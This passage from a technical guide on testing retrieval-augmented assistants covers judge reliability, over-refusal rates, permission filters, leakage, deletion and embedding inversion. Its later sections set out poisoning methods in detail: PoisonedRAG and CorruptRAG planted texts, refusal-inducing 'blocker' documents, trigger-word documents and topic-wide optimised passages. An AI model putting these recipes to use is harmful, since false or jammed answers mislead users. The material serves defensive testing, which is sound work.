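A language model then compares each answer with the expected one and rates it on five criteria, including faithfulness and completeness. An answer fails if it is unfaithful or if its average rating is below 0.5. This average can hide serious omissions. If the refund assistant did not mention that sale items are exempt, its answer could score zero for completeness and still pass.

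The team tested 24 combinations of a language model and an embedding model on 60 PDFs, with 50 questions per PDF. In 72,000 runs, RAG-TESTER flagged 21,633 failures, or 30%. A simpler generator without the three strategies flagged 20,293 in the same number of runs. The models were small or old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 Nano, so the failure rate doesn't reliably indicate how often today's best models would fail.

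To check the judge, Maiztegui and colleagues had four larger language models review 382 of the flagged failures from both generators. The review confirmed 80.6% of them, including six unclear cases that the team settled by hand. Roughly one flagged failure in five may therefore be false. That would be about 4,200 of RAG-TESTER's total, three times its lead of 1,340 over the simpler generator. The check pooled the two generators' results, and the lead would disappear if the judge's precision were 78% for RAG-TESTER and 83% for the simpler generator. The check also left out the answers that had passed.

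The advantage also depended on the models. RAG-TESTER flagged 25% more failures than the simpler generator on OpenAI's models but 3% fewer on the open-weight ones. The choice of documents made a larger difference. RAG-TESTER flagged 13,450 failures on 30 real PDFs and 8,183 on 30 written by a language model, so a company should test with its own documents where it can.

#### Near misses are harder

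An unanswerable question is fairly easy to recognise when it comes from an unrelated document, but harder when the search returns passages on the right subject that lack the one fact needed. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on the harder kind, using an old copy of the wiki for the video game Minecraft and questions about items added later, such as copper horse armour. The search found pages about iron and gold horse armour, and the models had to recognise that these did not answer the question.

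One model's reply was that its sources did not mention copper armour. Another's was that the armour did not exist and so gave no protection, and a third's contained a made-up figure. Thakur and colleagues counted only the first kind of reply as correct, because missing documentation does not prove that something doesn't exist. If a customer asks about refunds on gift cards that went on sale yesterday, a system could wrongly answer "we don't sell gift cards" or give a made-up refund period. A tester should record these two failures separately.

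Without retrieval, the models correctly declined to answer 17.1% of the unanswerable questions. With one search the average was 56.4%, but it fell to 46.4% when the models could run up to two more searches. One likely reason for the drop is that more searching turns up more passages that look relevant. The extra searches barely improved accuracy on answerable questions, which went from 68.5% to 69.3%. Adding both question rewriting and reranking also made all 12 models tested less likely to decline to answer. A team that upgrades its search should therefore retest with both unanswerable and answerable questions.

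A system that often admits ignorance may be refusing too much. One small model trained to abstain did so correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before the training, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Testers can check for this by asking each question twice, with and without the evidence, and comparing the results. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) did this with eight models and 194 scientific questions. With the correct answer present, the models declined to answer between 0% and 63% of the time. Removing the answer raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average, so refusals depended little on whether the answer was available.

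### When documents contradict each other

Models are also poor at reporting conflicts. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions from real company systems. The best model recognised a contradiction between documents in 44.3% of cases, and the weakest in 18.5%. When the documents lacked the answer, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest refusal rate, at 42.7%. It recognised only 26.9% of the contradictions, so a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. Most of the models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

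Clear instructions seem to help more with contradictions than with missing evidence. When the prompt included instructions for handling these problems, all 13 models recognised more contradictions, but only two refused unanswerable questions significantly more often. Miao and colleagues suggest that this is because a contradiction is visible in the text, whereas refusing requires the model to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. The questions tested with instructions differed from those tested without them, which may explain part of the effect.

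*ConflictScore* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for three models asked to summarize conflicting web pages in a few paragraphs. Telling the models to balance the two sides helped only modestly, and they still often committed to one. The company's instruction to the refund assistant should probably be concrete, such as "if two documents give different refund periods, state both and refer the customer to support", and the tester should check that it works.

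### When the document contradicts the model

The refund tests assume that the assistant should follow the company's documents. This is right for a refund policy, because the company sets it and the model's training data can contain at best an old copy, but it may be wrong for general facts. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a retrieved page that falsely claims cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that follows this page will misinform the user.

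RAG-TESTER's results include the reverse case. One question was about the main functions of the human respiratory system, which the document did not cover. The model gave a sensible answer from its own knowledge, but the judge recorded a failure because the model's instructions required it to admit when it lacked information. That verdict makes sense for an assistant restricted to company documents but not for a general study aid, so the specification has to state which one the system is.

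By default, most models follow the document. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed five models a sentence with a false answer to a factual question, such as the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. These rates fell to 85% and 84% when the models had given their own answer earlier in the conversation. Well-known facts were harder to override than obscure ones.

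Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, they followed the document between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. A test result therefore applies only to the prompt used in the test.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents had the least influence on models' answers when the fact was disputed or could change over time. Jeripity Venkata found no such pattern, but used mostly stable facts. If documents do have less influence on changeable facts, the 30-to-60 test matters more for a famous retailer whose old refund period is widely published online than for an unknown one.

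#### Finding out which source the model used

A model that answers correctly may have read the document, ignored it or guessed, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Chen and colleagues therefore asked models to state the document's answer and their own answer before resolving any difference. This helps with diagnosis, but the stated reasoning did not always control the final answer. When the researchers inserted errors into the reasoning, Gemini's accuracy was highly sensitive to them, but the Claude models' accuracy was not.

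A simpler method is to ask the same question with no documents, then with the correct document, then with an altered one. If the assistant answers "30 days" in all three cases, the document has no visible influence. If it answers "I don't know", then "30 days", then "60 days", it is following the document.

#### How reliable the documents have to be

Whether following documents is the better policy depends on how often they are right. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, make this precise. They give a system 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If π is the share of documents that are right, any fixed rule for choosing between document and model has the average score:

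S(π) = π × S(right documents) + (1 − π) × S(wrong documents)

This is a straight line, so a rule that does well with reliable documents can do badly with unreliable ones. In tests with one of Alibaba's Qwen models, methods that followed the documents scored between 64 and 72 points per 100 questions when the documents were right, and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. Methods that relied on the model's own knowledge avoided most of that loss but scored lower when the documents were right.

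Suppose one rule scores 70 with right documents and −60 with wrong ones, while a more sceptical rule scores 40 and −10. The two rules score equally when π, the share of documents that are right, is 62.5%. At 99%, the first rule scores about 69 and the sceptical rule about 40. At 50%, they score 5 and 15. A company's policy documents should be far above the 62.5% threshold, but a public forum may not be, so it makes sense to use a different rule for each source.

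How much a retrieved document changes a model's prediction doesn't show whether the document is right. Pham Van and Tran tested AdaCAD, a method that gives the document more weight the more it changes the prediction. They gave a Llama model wrong documents for questions it could answer correctly without them. The model answered 20% of these questions wrongly with an ordinary prompt and 70% with AdaCAD. Their own system does better by estimating the reliability of each source, but someone has to specify how often the documents are right.

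Under their scoring, an answer that is right with probability q earns 2q − 1 points on average, so the assistant should answer only if q is above one half. If a wrong answer loses c points instead of 1, the threshold becomes c / (1 + c). For example, if a company considers a false refund promise four times as bad as a correct answer is good, its assistant should answer only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be right.

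Prompts that encourage scepticism involve the same trade-off. Chen and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to override documents that conflict with established facts, and its accuracy on deliberately altered documents rose from 63.0% to 73.5%. The gain was large when the alteration swapped one name for another and negligible when it changed a date. All the documents in that comparison contained alterations, so it doesn't measure how often the instruction makes the model reject a surprising document that is correct. A company that adds such a prompt should repeat the 30-to-60 test, because the assistant may now disregard a genuine change of policy.

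## Testing permissions, deletion and leakage

An accurate answer can still be a security failure. Suppose a customer asks the refund assistant how much goodwill credit support staff can offer, and it answers "up to £40". The figure is right, but it comes from the staff handbook, which customers are not allowed to read. The tests in the previous section would pass this answer because they only compare answers with documents, so a permission test must also take account of who asked.

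A retriever ranks chunks by relevance, and a confidential chunk may be the most relevant one in the store. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, define a secure search by two conditions:

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here u is the user, θ the minimum relevance and P the access policy. An ordinary vector search checks only the first condition. Arceo and Narsing put 300 documents from three invented departments in one system and sent it 300 questions in which a user from one department asked about another department's documents. The system returned at least one forbidden chunk for 98% to 100% of the questions without a permission filter, and for none of them with a filter.

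Ordinary questions were enough to cause these leaks. The team also tried 90 prompt injections, which retrieved forbidden text 62% to 80% of the time without the filter and never with it. The filter checks the user's identity and the document's label, so the wording of the prompt has no effect on it.

### Filtering before or after the search

A pre-filter excludes forbidden chunks before the search chooses its results. *TigerVector* (2025) describes a database that marks the permitted entries and then checks each candidate against the marks, so a single search produces *k* results. A post-filter drops forbidden chunks after the search has ranked everything. OpenFGA's *rag authorization*, a guide to adding permission checks, describes post-filtering as the most common approach.

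The two methods can return different numbers of results. If the refund assistant retrieves five chunks and the four nearest come from the staff handbook, a post-filter leaves the customer with at most one. A pre-filter returns five if the customer is allowed to read at least five chunks.

A system with a post-filter can compensate by fetching more candidates. *SIEVE* (2025) gives the usual rule, where s is the share of the store that the user may read:

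candidates = k / s

For five results and a customer who may read 1% of the store, the system fetches 500 candidates. If too few survive the filter, it searches again with twice as many. Even if permitted chunks were scattered randomly through the ranking, the first 500 candidates would include fewer than five permitted chunks about 44% of the time, and the first 1,000 about 3% of the time.

Filtering the results of a vector search can leave fewer chunks than filtering a random selection. *flexvec* (2026) reports a search for one type of message, which made up 3,961 of 240,000 chunks. The system took the 200 nearest chunks, and the filter left one, whereas a random 200 would have left about three. This filter selected by message type, but a permission filter can fail in the same way. The user then gets a less complete answer or an unnecessary "I don't know", with no error message.

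Arceo and Narsing measured the share of relevant chunks that a post-filtered search found in its top five results. It fell from 100% in a store of 100 chunks to 0.2% in a store of 50,000. At all four store sizes they tested, the share was exactly 100 divided by the number of chunks. This pattern may come from how they built the test, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

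A post-filter also lets forbidden text leave the store unchecked, so any reranker, cache or log that handles the results before the filter will receive that text. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of RAG defences, cites a study by Namboothiri in which searching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. A post-filter can still keep the text from the language model, as it did in Arceo and Narsing's tests, so the tester needs to find out where the filter runs.

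A third option is a separate index for each role. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HoneyBee*, found that this took 27 times the storage of a single index, because documents that several roles can read have to be copied. Their own system, which copies documents more selectively, took 1.4 times the storage of a single index and ran up to six times faster than post-filtering.

| Method | Number of results | Forbidden text | Main cost |
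|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filter | *k*, if enough permitted chunks exist | Stays in the store | The database must support it |
| Post-filter | Often fewer than *k* | Leaves the store before the check | Larger or repeated searches |
| Index per role | *k*, if enough permitted chunks exist | Stays in other indexes | Storage |

A search can return *k* results and still miss better ones, because most vector stores save time by examining only part of the index. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) cites evidence that filters can make such searches miss good matches. A tester can check for this by comparing the filtered results with those from an exhaustive search of the permitted chunks.

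### A test with two users

Suppose the refund company has private agreements with two business customers, a hotel and a café. A tester working on the isolated copy could proceed as follows:

1. Create an account for each customer and add a set of private documents for each. The hotel's agreement allows refunds for 41 days and the café's for 53, and each set contains its own made-up word.
2. Write questions in pairs, one about the hotel's documents and one about the café's.
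3. Ask every question from both accounts, starting a new conversation each time.
4. Record the chunks that the search returned, the chunks that reached the model, the answer and its citations.

| Question | From the hotel's account | From the café's account |
|---|---|---|
| How long does the hotel have to claim a refund? | The hotel's agreement and "41 days" | None of the hotel's chunks |
| How long does the café have to claim a refund? | None of the café's chunks | The café's agreement and "53 days" |

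The permitted questions serve as a control. Without them, a document that never entered the index would look perfectly protected.

Inspecting the chunks matters because the model may receive the hotel's agreement and happen not to mention the 41 days. The answer then looks safe, but a reworded question could reveal the number. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* does the same for assistants with stored memories, scoring the text assembled for the model as well as the output.

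The tester should also include a document without a permission label, which the system should treat as forbidden. When Liu and colleagues removed 12.5% of the labels in a system that treated unlabelled documents as open, the model again copied protected text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. Another test should use a question that needs both permitted and forbidden sources, such as the hotel asking how its terms compare with the café's. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) gives three options for such questions: refuse, answer the permitted part and explain the omission, or ask the user to narrow the question. The company should choose one before the test.

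Finally, the tester should send requests straight to the search service, bypassing the company's app. Arceo and Narsing point out that if the app applies the filter, a modified app can skip it.

### Caches, summaries and citations

A permission filter on the search does not protect text that has already left the store. The tester should look for the markers in each of these places:

- **Saved answers.** If the system caches answers by question alone, the café may receive an answer that it prepared for the hotel. The tester should ask from the permitted account first and from the forbidden account immediately afterwards.
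- **Summaries.** An automatic summary of all business agreements may include the hotel's 41 days. It should be at least as restricted as its most restricted source.
- **Citations.** A document title such as "Closure of the Leeds shop" reveals the secret even if the answer quotes nothing. File names and link previews can do the same.
- **Conversation history.** Arceo and Narsing warn that conversations can retain earlier context without rechecking permissions. The tester should withdraw a permission halfway through a conversation and ask again.
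- **Logs.** Harang (2024), in *Practical LLM Security*, a talk on the findings of NVIDIA's security team, points out that logs may contain long extracts from retrieved documents. The people who can read the logs may have no right to read the documents.

Refusals can leak information too. In an example from Harang's talk, an assistant says it can find no references to "project cass" but refuses to discuss "project cassiterite". The refusal confirms that the project exists. A tester should ask about both a restricted name and an invented one, and check that the replies are indistinguishable.

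### Permission failures in working systems

By 2024, Harang's team had tested dozens of systems and found, among other problems, incorrect permissions on confidential documents. People are bad at setting and maintaining permissions, and a good search tool quickly finds the documents they forgot to protect. In October 2025, NVIDIA described three common versions of the problem: the permissions were wrong in the original source, the RAG store did not copy them correctly, or changes took too long to reach the store. The second often happens because the indexing software reads the source with an account that can read everything. NVIDIA gives no counts, so it is unclear how often each fault occurs.

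The 2024 audit of Ask Astro found a flaw that could have exposed private documents. The assistant's database library was meant to neutralise quotation marks in users' questions, but certain combinations of backslashes defeated this protection. Trail of Bits explains that part of a question could then become a database command that read from a second collection. The maintainers fixed the library. The two-user test would probably have missed this flaw because ordinary questions don't contain such combinations, so finding it requires a fuzzer that sends malformed text to the search service.

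Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* reports that Microsoft's assistant summarised emails labelled confidential, despite policies meant to prevent this. The fault affected users' Drafts and Sent Items folders. It came to light on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft began deploying a fix in early February. Microsoft told ITPro, as quoted in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see.

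That may well be true, since the affected emails were the users' own. The broken rule limited what the assistant could process, not who could read the email. Testing such a rule requires a marker document that the user may open but the assistant may not use. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes such a check after the fix. Copilot withheld the content of a labelled email about an invented project but reported that it had found an internal reference.

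### Extracting documents through repeated questions

Some users are allowed to ask questions about a document but not to obtain a copy of it. For example, a publisher might sell access to an assistant that answers from its market reports. A customer could try to recover a report piece by piece, using each answer to choose the next question.

Liu and colleagues tested for leakage with 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. Without protection, their models copied 20-token passages in 64% to 89% of cases. A guard that blanked out any run of eight words matching a protected source reduced the copying to zero. But an attacker who could see each reply and adapt the next question still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from the Qwen3-8B model in three questions, up from 3.3% after one.

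The guard blocked the documents' wording but let their facts through. A tester who measured only copied text, or who stopped after one question, would have judged the guard a success. Of the 118 studies in the survey, 51 gave the attacker a single question, and only 11 let the attacker adapt over several. For the publisher's assistant, a tester could plant a report with 20 invented facts, allow each test account 30 questions and count the facts recovered in total.

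### Deletion as a separate boundary

A system can enforce permissions perfectly and still answer from a document that the company has deleted. Deleting the original does not automatically remove its chunks, vectors, saved answers or backups. After its audit of Ask Astro, Trail of Bits recommended automatically passing deletions on to the store.

In August 2026, Eric (2026), in *資料投毒與知識庫污染*, a Chinese-language article on data poisoning, demonstrated the problem with an invented refund policy. The experiment had 20 runs, five in each of four states:

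| State | Version the source list treated as valid | Version the search returned |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30 days | 30 days |
| Poisoned by an unreviewed edit | 180 days | 180 days |
| Edit revoked, corpus not rebuilt | 30 days | 180 days, in all five runs |
| Edit revoked, corpus rebuilt | 30 days | 30 days |

This small synthetic demonstration used one document and a search based on shared words, with no vector store. The search read only the corpus, and revoking the edit did not change it, so the outcome followed from the design. The experiment shows how a revoked policy can stay in use but does not measure how often this happens.

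To test deletion, the tester adds a marker document, confirms that the search returns it for a test question, deletes it at the source and repeats the question at intervals. The tester should report how long the marker takes to disappear from the search results, the cache and any second copy of the index. The tester should then restore a backup on the isolated copy, because an old backup can bring the document back.

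### Recovering text from embeddings

A deleted chunk's vector may remain on disk even after searches stop returning the chunk. Many vector stores only mark an entry as deleted, because removing it would mean repairing the index. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 entries from ChromaDB. Ordinary queries no longer found the entries, but they recovered all 500 vectors from the index file. The FAISS index they tested had no delete function at all. The researchers could not extract vectors from Weaviate's files, but inferred that the data remained because the database grew after the deletion.

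The team then used Vec2Text, a program that reconstructs text from an embedding. It starts with a guess and repeatedly revises it to bring the guess's embedding closer to the stored one. This attack requires access to the raw files, for example through a stolen backup or a dishonest administrator.

The results varied greatly. The researchers measured overlap with ROUGE-L, which compares the sequence of words in two texts and runs from 0 to 1.

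| Deleted text | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|
| 98 biographies of living people | 25.5% of names and 46.4% of places (ROUGE-L 0.185) |
| 1,000 invented clinical records | 49.9% of surnames and 28.0% of diagnoses (ROUGE-L 0.085) |
| Real intensive-care notes | Almost nothing (ROUGE-L 0.005) |
| Text embedded with an OpenAI model | Very little (ROUGE-L 0.020) |

Some correct names could have come from similar records still in the store. To check, the team chose 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere else, and recovered at least one name or place from nine of them. The poor result on real clinical notes offers little reassurance because retraining the program on medical text and changing how it generated text raised the score to 0.232 on the records the team set aside for that test.

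Chakraborttii and colleagues also conclude that an attacker need not know which embedding model the victim used. They base this on reconstructed texts that scored as similar to the originals under other models, but this does not test an attack on those models' vectors. The OpenAI result suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

Rebuilding the index removes deleted vectors from the new files but not from earlier copies. The researchers instead propose encrypting the vectors at deletion and destroying the key, which reduced recovery to zero in their tests. A backup made before the encryption would still be readable, so the company also needs to limit how long it keeps backups. To check all of this without reconstructing any text, a tester can save a marker's vector before deleting the document, then look for the same numbers in the index files and backups.

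## How poisoned entries reach the answer

A permission filter controls who can read a document, but it doesn't help when an attacker has written one that everyone may read. Suppose an attacker falsely claims on a public forum that customers have 37 days to claim a refund. Because the post is public, the search can return it for any customer's question. The post changes the answer only if the search returns it and the model then bases its answer on it rather than on the company's policy.

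### The two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, turned these two steps into conditions that a planted text has to meet. The text must reach the top *k* for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's answer when the text is its only context (the generation condition). In a real prompt the planted text usually appears alongside genuine chunks, so meeting the second condition doesn't guarantee success. Zou and colleagues reason that a text that produces the attacker's answer on its own is also more likely to produce it alongside other chunks. *ToxicRAG* (2026) still uses both conditions.

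Formally, the attacker looks for the set of planted texts Γ that gives the highest attack success rate (ASR) when added to the corpus D:

max_Γ ASR(D ∪ Γ)

The attacker can't solve this directly, because they can't read the corpus or query the model. They can work on the two conditions instead, which require neither kind of access.

The conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, but a copy of the question makes no claim. A persuasive false claim may be worded so differently from the question that the search ranks it too low. Zou and colleagues therefore build each planted text P from two parts:

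P = S ⊕ I

Here ⊕ joins two texts, S is meant to satisfy the retrieval condition, and I is meant to satisfy the generation condition. The attacker writes I first, asking a language model for about 30 words that support the false answer. They then give I to a model as its only context and request a new version if the model doesn't give the false answer. This took fewer than three attempts on average in each of the three datasets tested.

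The method for S depends on what the attacker knows. In the black-box setting, S is simply the target question, which leaves every planted text with the same telltale opening. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and can start from the question and swap words to maximise:

Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S ⊕ I))

Here Q is the target question, f_Q and f_T are the retriever's encoders for questions and texts, and Sim is the dot product or cosine similarity. This search took about 26 seconds per text. The optimised words often look like nonsense, but the claim after them stays readable.

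### The original experiment

The best-known result comes from a 2024 experiment on models that are now several generations old. Zou and colleagues took 100 questions with short factual answers from the Natural Questions dataset, whose corpus held 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts. They used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each question and planted five texts per question in the corpus. The system passed the top five search results to Google's PaLM 2. In the black-box setting, 97% of the answers matched the attacker's. Without the attack, the system answered 70% of the questions correctly.

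Comparing other kinds of planted text shows why both conditions matter. Each attack in the table planted five texts per question in the same corpus.

| Planted text | Retrieval F1 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Question followed by false claim | 0.96 | 97% |
| Question only | 1.00 | 3% |
| False claim only | 0.48 | 69% |
| Text optimised only for retrieval | 0.99 | 1% |
| Instruction to give the false answer, including the question | 0.73 | 62% |
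| Text optimised only to steer the model | 0.00 | 2% |

F1 combines the share of retrieved texts that were planted with the share of planted texts that the search retrieved. The two shares are equal here because there were five of each, so an F1 of 0.48 means about 2.4 of the five retrieved texts were planted. Planted texts containing only the question filled all five places but almost never produced the false answer. The false claim was persuasive on its own, but the search often failed to retrieve it.

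The text in the fourth row came from an earlier attack, described in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), that was designed to mislead the retriever. Its 1% success rate here doesn't mean it failed at that goal, but it does show that a paper can report near-perfect "attack success" in retrieval for entries that would almost never change an answer.

A poisoned entry does not always need separate text to get it retrieved. On the HotpotQA question set, the false claim alone had an F1 of 0.99 and succeeded every time. A claim written to answer a question may already share enough of the question's wording to rank highly. A tester should therefore try a plain false claim first, since anyone can write one.

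The 97% figure has an important limitation. With five planted texts and five places, the model usually saw little or no genuine evidence. Zou and colleagues also varied the number of planted texts among the five that the model received:

| Planted texts among the five | Attack success, Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 100% |

One planted text among five still changed nearly half the answers. The other four did not necessarily contain the right answer, so the planted text may not always have contradicted a clear majority.

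Of 1,000 questions that the attack did not target, 0.3% retrieved a planted text in the black-box setting, and none of the answers changed. A company that checks its assistant with a general set of questions would probably not notice the attack.

Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the output. People who read the answers found nearly the same rate for PaLM 2 (98%) but a lower one for GPT-4 (92% instead of 97%). In one case, the planted text said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe". GPT-4 repeated this and then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber as the composer, but the automatic check still counted the attack as successful.

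### One entry instead of five

Planting five texts for every question takes more effort than planting one and is easier to notice. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question, in an attack they call CorruptRAG. The attacker doesn't know the retriever, the model or the corpus, but does know the correct answer. Knowing the answer is a mild assumption for a question about a refund policy, which anyone can look up.

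CorruptRAG's planted text also begins with the question, then describes the correct answer as outdated and presents the false one as confirmed by the latest data. Unlike PoisonedRAG's texts, it therefore gives the model a reason to discount the genuine texts beside it. A second version uses a language model to rewrite these statements as a more natural passage, so that the false claim might also affect related questions.

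The table shows results on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, one planted text per question and five retrieved texts.

| Attack | Planted text retrieved | Attack success | Success when retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 99% | 69% | 70% |
| Direct instruction | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| CorruptRAG, first version | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| CorruptRAG, second version | 98% | 95% | 97% |

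The last column divides the third by the second. CorruptRAG and PoisonedRAG entries reached the model equally often, so CorruptRAG's whole gain over PoisonedRAG came from the generation condition. More of the direct-instruction attempts failed in the search than in the model. With GPT-4o, the first version of CorruptRAG succeeded 89% of the time and PoisonedRAG 52%.

The retrieval F1 for CorruptRAG is only 0.33, which looks poor beside PoisonedRAG's original 0.96. It is in fact the maximum. A single planted text can fill at most one of five places, so even perfect retrieval gives:

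F1 = 2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1) = 0.33

F1 scores are comparable only between attacks that plant the same number of texts. The share of questions for which the retriever returned at least one planted text is easier to interpret.

When Zhang, Chen and colleagues moved the question from the beginning of the poisoned text to the end, the search still returned the text 98% of the time, but the success rate of the first version fell from 97% to 78%. A tester whose first post fails should therefore vary its layout before concluding that the model resists the claim.

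CorruptRAG also remained more effective when the team added more correct passages to the context. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, while that of the first version of CorruptRAG fell from 97% to 80%.

The tactic is hard for a company to handle because it imitates legitimate updates, as the GhostWriter attack on assistants' memories did. For the refund assistant, a tester could write a forum post saying that the 30-day period no longer applies and the current period is 37 days. A model that follows this post has accepted an update from a source with no authority to issue one. The model should change its answer if the same statement appears in the official policy.

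### Entries that cause refusals

An attacker may want the system to give no answer rather than a false one. For example, a seller with bad reviews might want an assistant to say it lacks information about the product. Customers can check a false refund period against the website, but they have nothing to check if the assistant says it doesn't know.

In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) describe jamming, an attack that plants one "blocker" document to target one question. The attacker doesn't know the retriever, the model or the number of documents retrieved (*k*), but knows the exact wording of the question and can query the system and edit the document as often as they like.

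The blocker has the same two parts as PoisonedRAG's texts. The first part is the question itself, which was enough to get more than 97% of the blockers retrieved. The second part starts as 50 meaningless tokens. The attacker repeatedly picks one position, tries 32 replacement tokens there, and asks the system the question with each version in the corpus. The attacker then keeps the version whose answer has the embedding closest to that of a chosen refusal. The resulting blocker contains no instruction for a filter to detect.

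Across six small and medium-sized open models, the blockers jammed between 28% and 73% of the questions. Almost all the blockers reached the model, so when one failed, it was usually because it didn't meet the generation condition. The team also found that a blocker's content mattered, so it doesn't work merely by pushing a useful document out of the top five.

This method would be hard to use against most real systems. A blocker took 160 rounds on average, or roughly 5,000 questions, and each question had to follow an edit to the indexed document. This would be impossible against an assistant that indexes its forum once a day. The attacker could prepare the blocker on another system, but blockers made for one model jammed at most 19% of questions on another, even with the same corpus and retriever.

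An attacker can write a plain instruction to refuse without searching for optimised text. Its success rate ranged from under 10% to 90%, depending on the model, the data and the kind of refusal. Models more readily followed an instruction to say they lacked information than one to call the question harmful. A tester should begin with this simpler attack and try optimised text only if the model resists it.

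Counting refusals needs more care than counting false answers, because assistants refuse some questions even without an attack. Shafran and colleagues therefore counted only questions that the system had answered before they planted the blocker. They also found that comparing embeddings did not reliably identify refusals. In one case, a model gave a long reply saying it could not determine how many seasons a television series had. Because the reply was mostly about the series, its similarity score was 0.78 against the original answer and only 0.34 against the intended refusal.

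### Entries that wait for a trigger

The attacks described so far work only if the attacker knows the question in advance. Customers word the same question in many ways, so an attacker may instead target every question that mentions a certain word. In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) planted one document designed so that the search would return it only when the question contains a trigger, such as a brand name.

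Repeating the trigger in the document did not work, because the search never returned it. The attacker instead takes n ordinary questions qⱼ, adds the trigger t to each, and looks for a document P that minimises:

L = (1/n) × Σ [sim(P, qⱼ) − sim(P, qⱼ ⊕ t)]

The first term penalises similarity to questions without the trigger, and the second rewards similarity to questions with it. If a document scores 0.3 for an ordinary question and 0.8 for the same question with the trigger, that pair contributes −0.5. A document equally similar to both versions gains nothing, because the terms cancel.

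A command follows this retrieval string, for example to refuse or to express a negative opinion. If the model does not follow the command, the attacker adds a third string, optimised to make it comply. For these steps, the attacker needs the parameters of both the retriever and the generator. Chaudhari and colleagues later dropped parts of this requirement. One document they optimised on a public retriever also worked in NVIDIA's ChatRTX, whose retriever they did not know.

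In the main tests, the search missed the document for 0% to 10.7% of questions with the trigger. When the document did reach the model, the refusal attack succeeded in 67% to 100% of cases. The baseline changes how some of these results look:

| Trigger and model | Refusals without the attack | Refusals when the document was retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| "netflix", Llama 3 8B | 12.0% | 93.3% |
| "spotify", Vicuna 7B | 16.0% | 100.0% |
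| "spotify", Gemma 7B | 57.3% | 66.7% |

In the last row, the model already refused more than half the questions, so the document raised the refusal rate by only about 9 percentage points. Negative opinions were a cleaner measure because they never occurred without the attack, and they occurred in 80% to 96% of cases with it.

The main tests used Contriever, a retriever that is common in this research and unusually easy to attack. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) compared nine retrievers and found that one optimised passage could reach Contriever's top ten for every tested question on a topic. Other retrievers were much harder to attack with one passage, so results on Contriever are a poor guide to how often a trigger would work on them.

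A tester can check for triggers by writing pairs of questions that differ only in whether they include a product name. If the planted post reaches the top *k* for "How long do I have to return a Brightwell kettle?" but not for "How long do I have to return a kettle?", the made-up brand is acting as a trigger.

#### From one question to a whole topic

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested attackers who know the topic of future questions but not their wording. The attacker collects sample questions, averages their embeddings and writes a passage that starts with the false information and ends with words optimised to bring the passage's vector as close as possible to that average. The attacker needs the retriever's parameters but never reads the corpus.

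Against six of the nine retrievers, this attack used ten passages in a corpus of 8.8 million to reach the top ten results for more than half of the unseen questions on the topic. It was much less effective on questions spanning unrelated subjects, because their embeddings are too spread out for a few passages to be close to all of them. With most retrievers, a hundred passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of these questions.

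Ben-Tov and Sharif measured both conditions in a small case study. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books into Open WebUI, a popular open-source chat application, and added ten passages that disparaged the main character, which they had optimised on other data. Of 20 questions, 13 retrieved a planted passage among the top three results, and 7 received a negative answer. Without the optimised words, the same disparaging text was retrieved for only one question and changed no answers. If every negative answer followed a retrieval, the answer reflected the planted claim in 7 of those 13 cases.

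### Why the dot product gives an attacker more room

A longer vector raises a text's dot-product score but not its cosine score. Suppose the best genuine chunk scores s for a question q. Under the dot product, a planted text p outranks it whenever the angle θ between q and p is less than 90 degrees and:

|p| > s / (|q| × cos θ)

For example, if the question's vector has length 1 and the refund clause scores 0.9, a forum post whose vector is at 60 degrees to the question's outranks the clause once the post's vector is longer than 1.8. Under cosine similarity, the attacker would have to reduce the angle.

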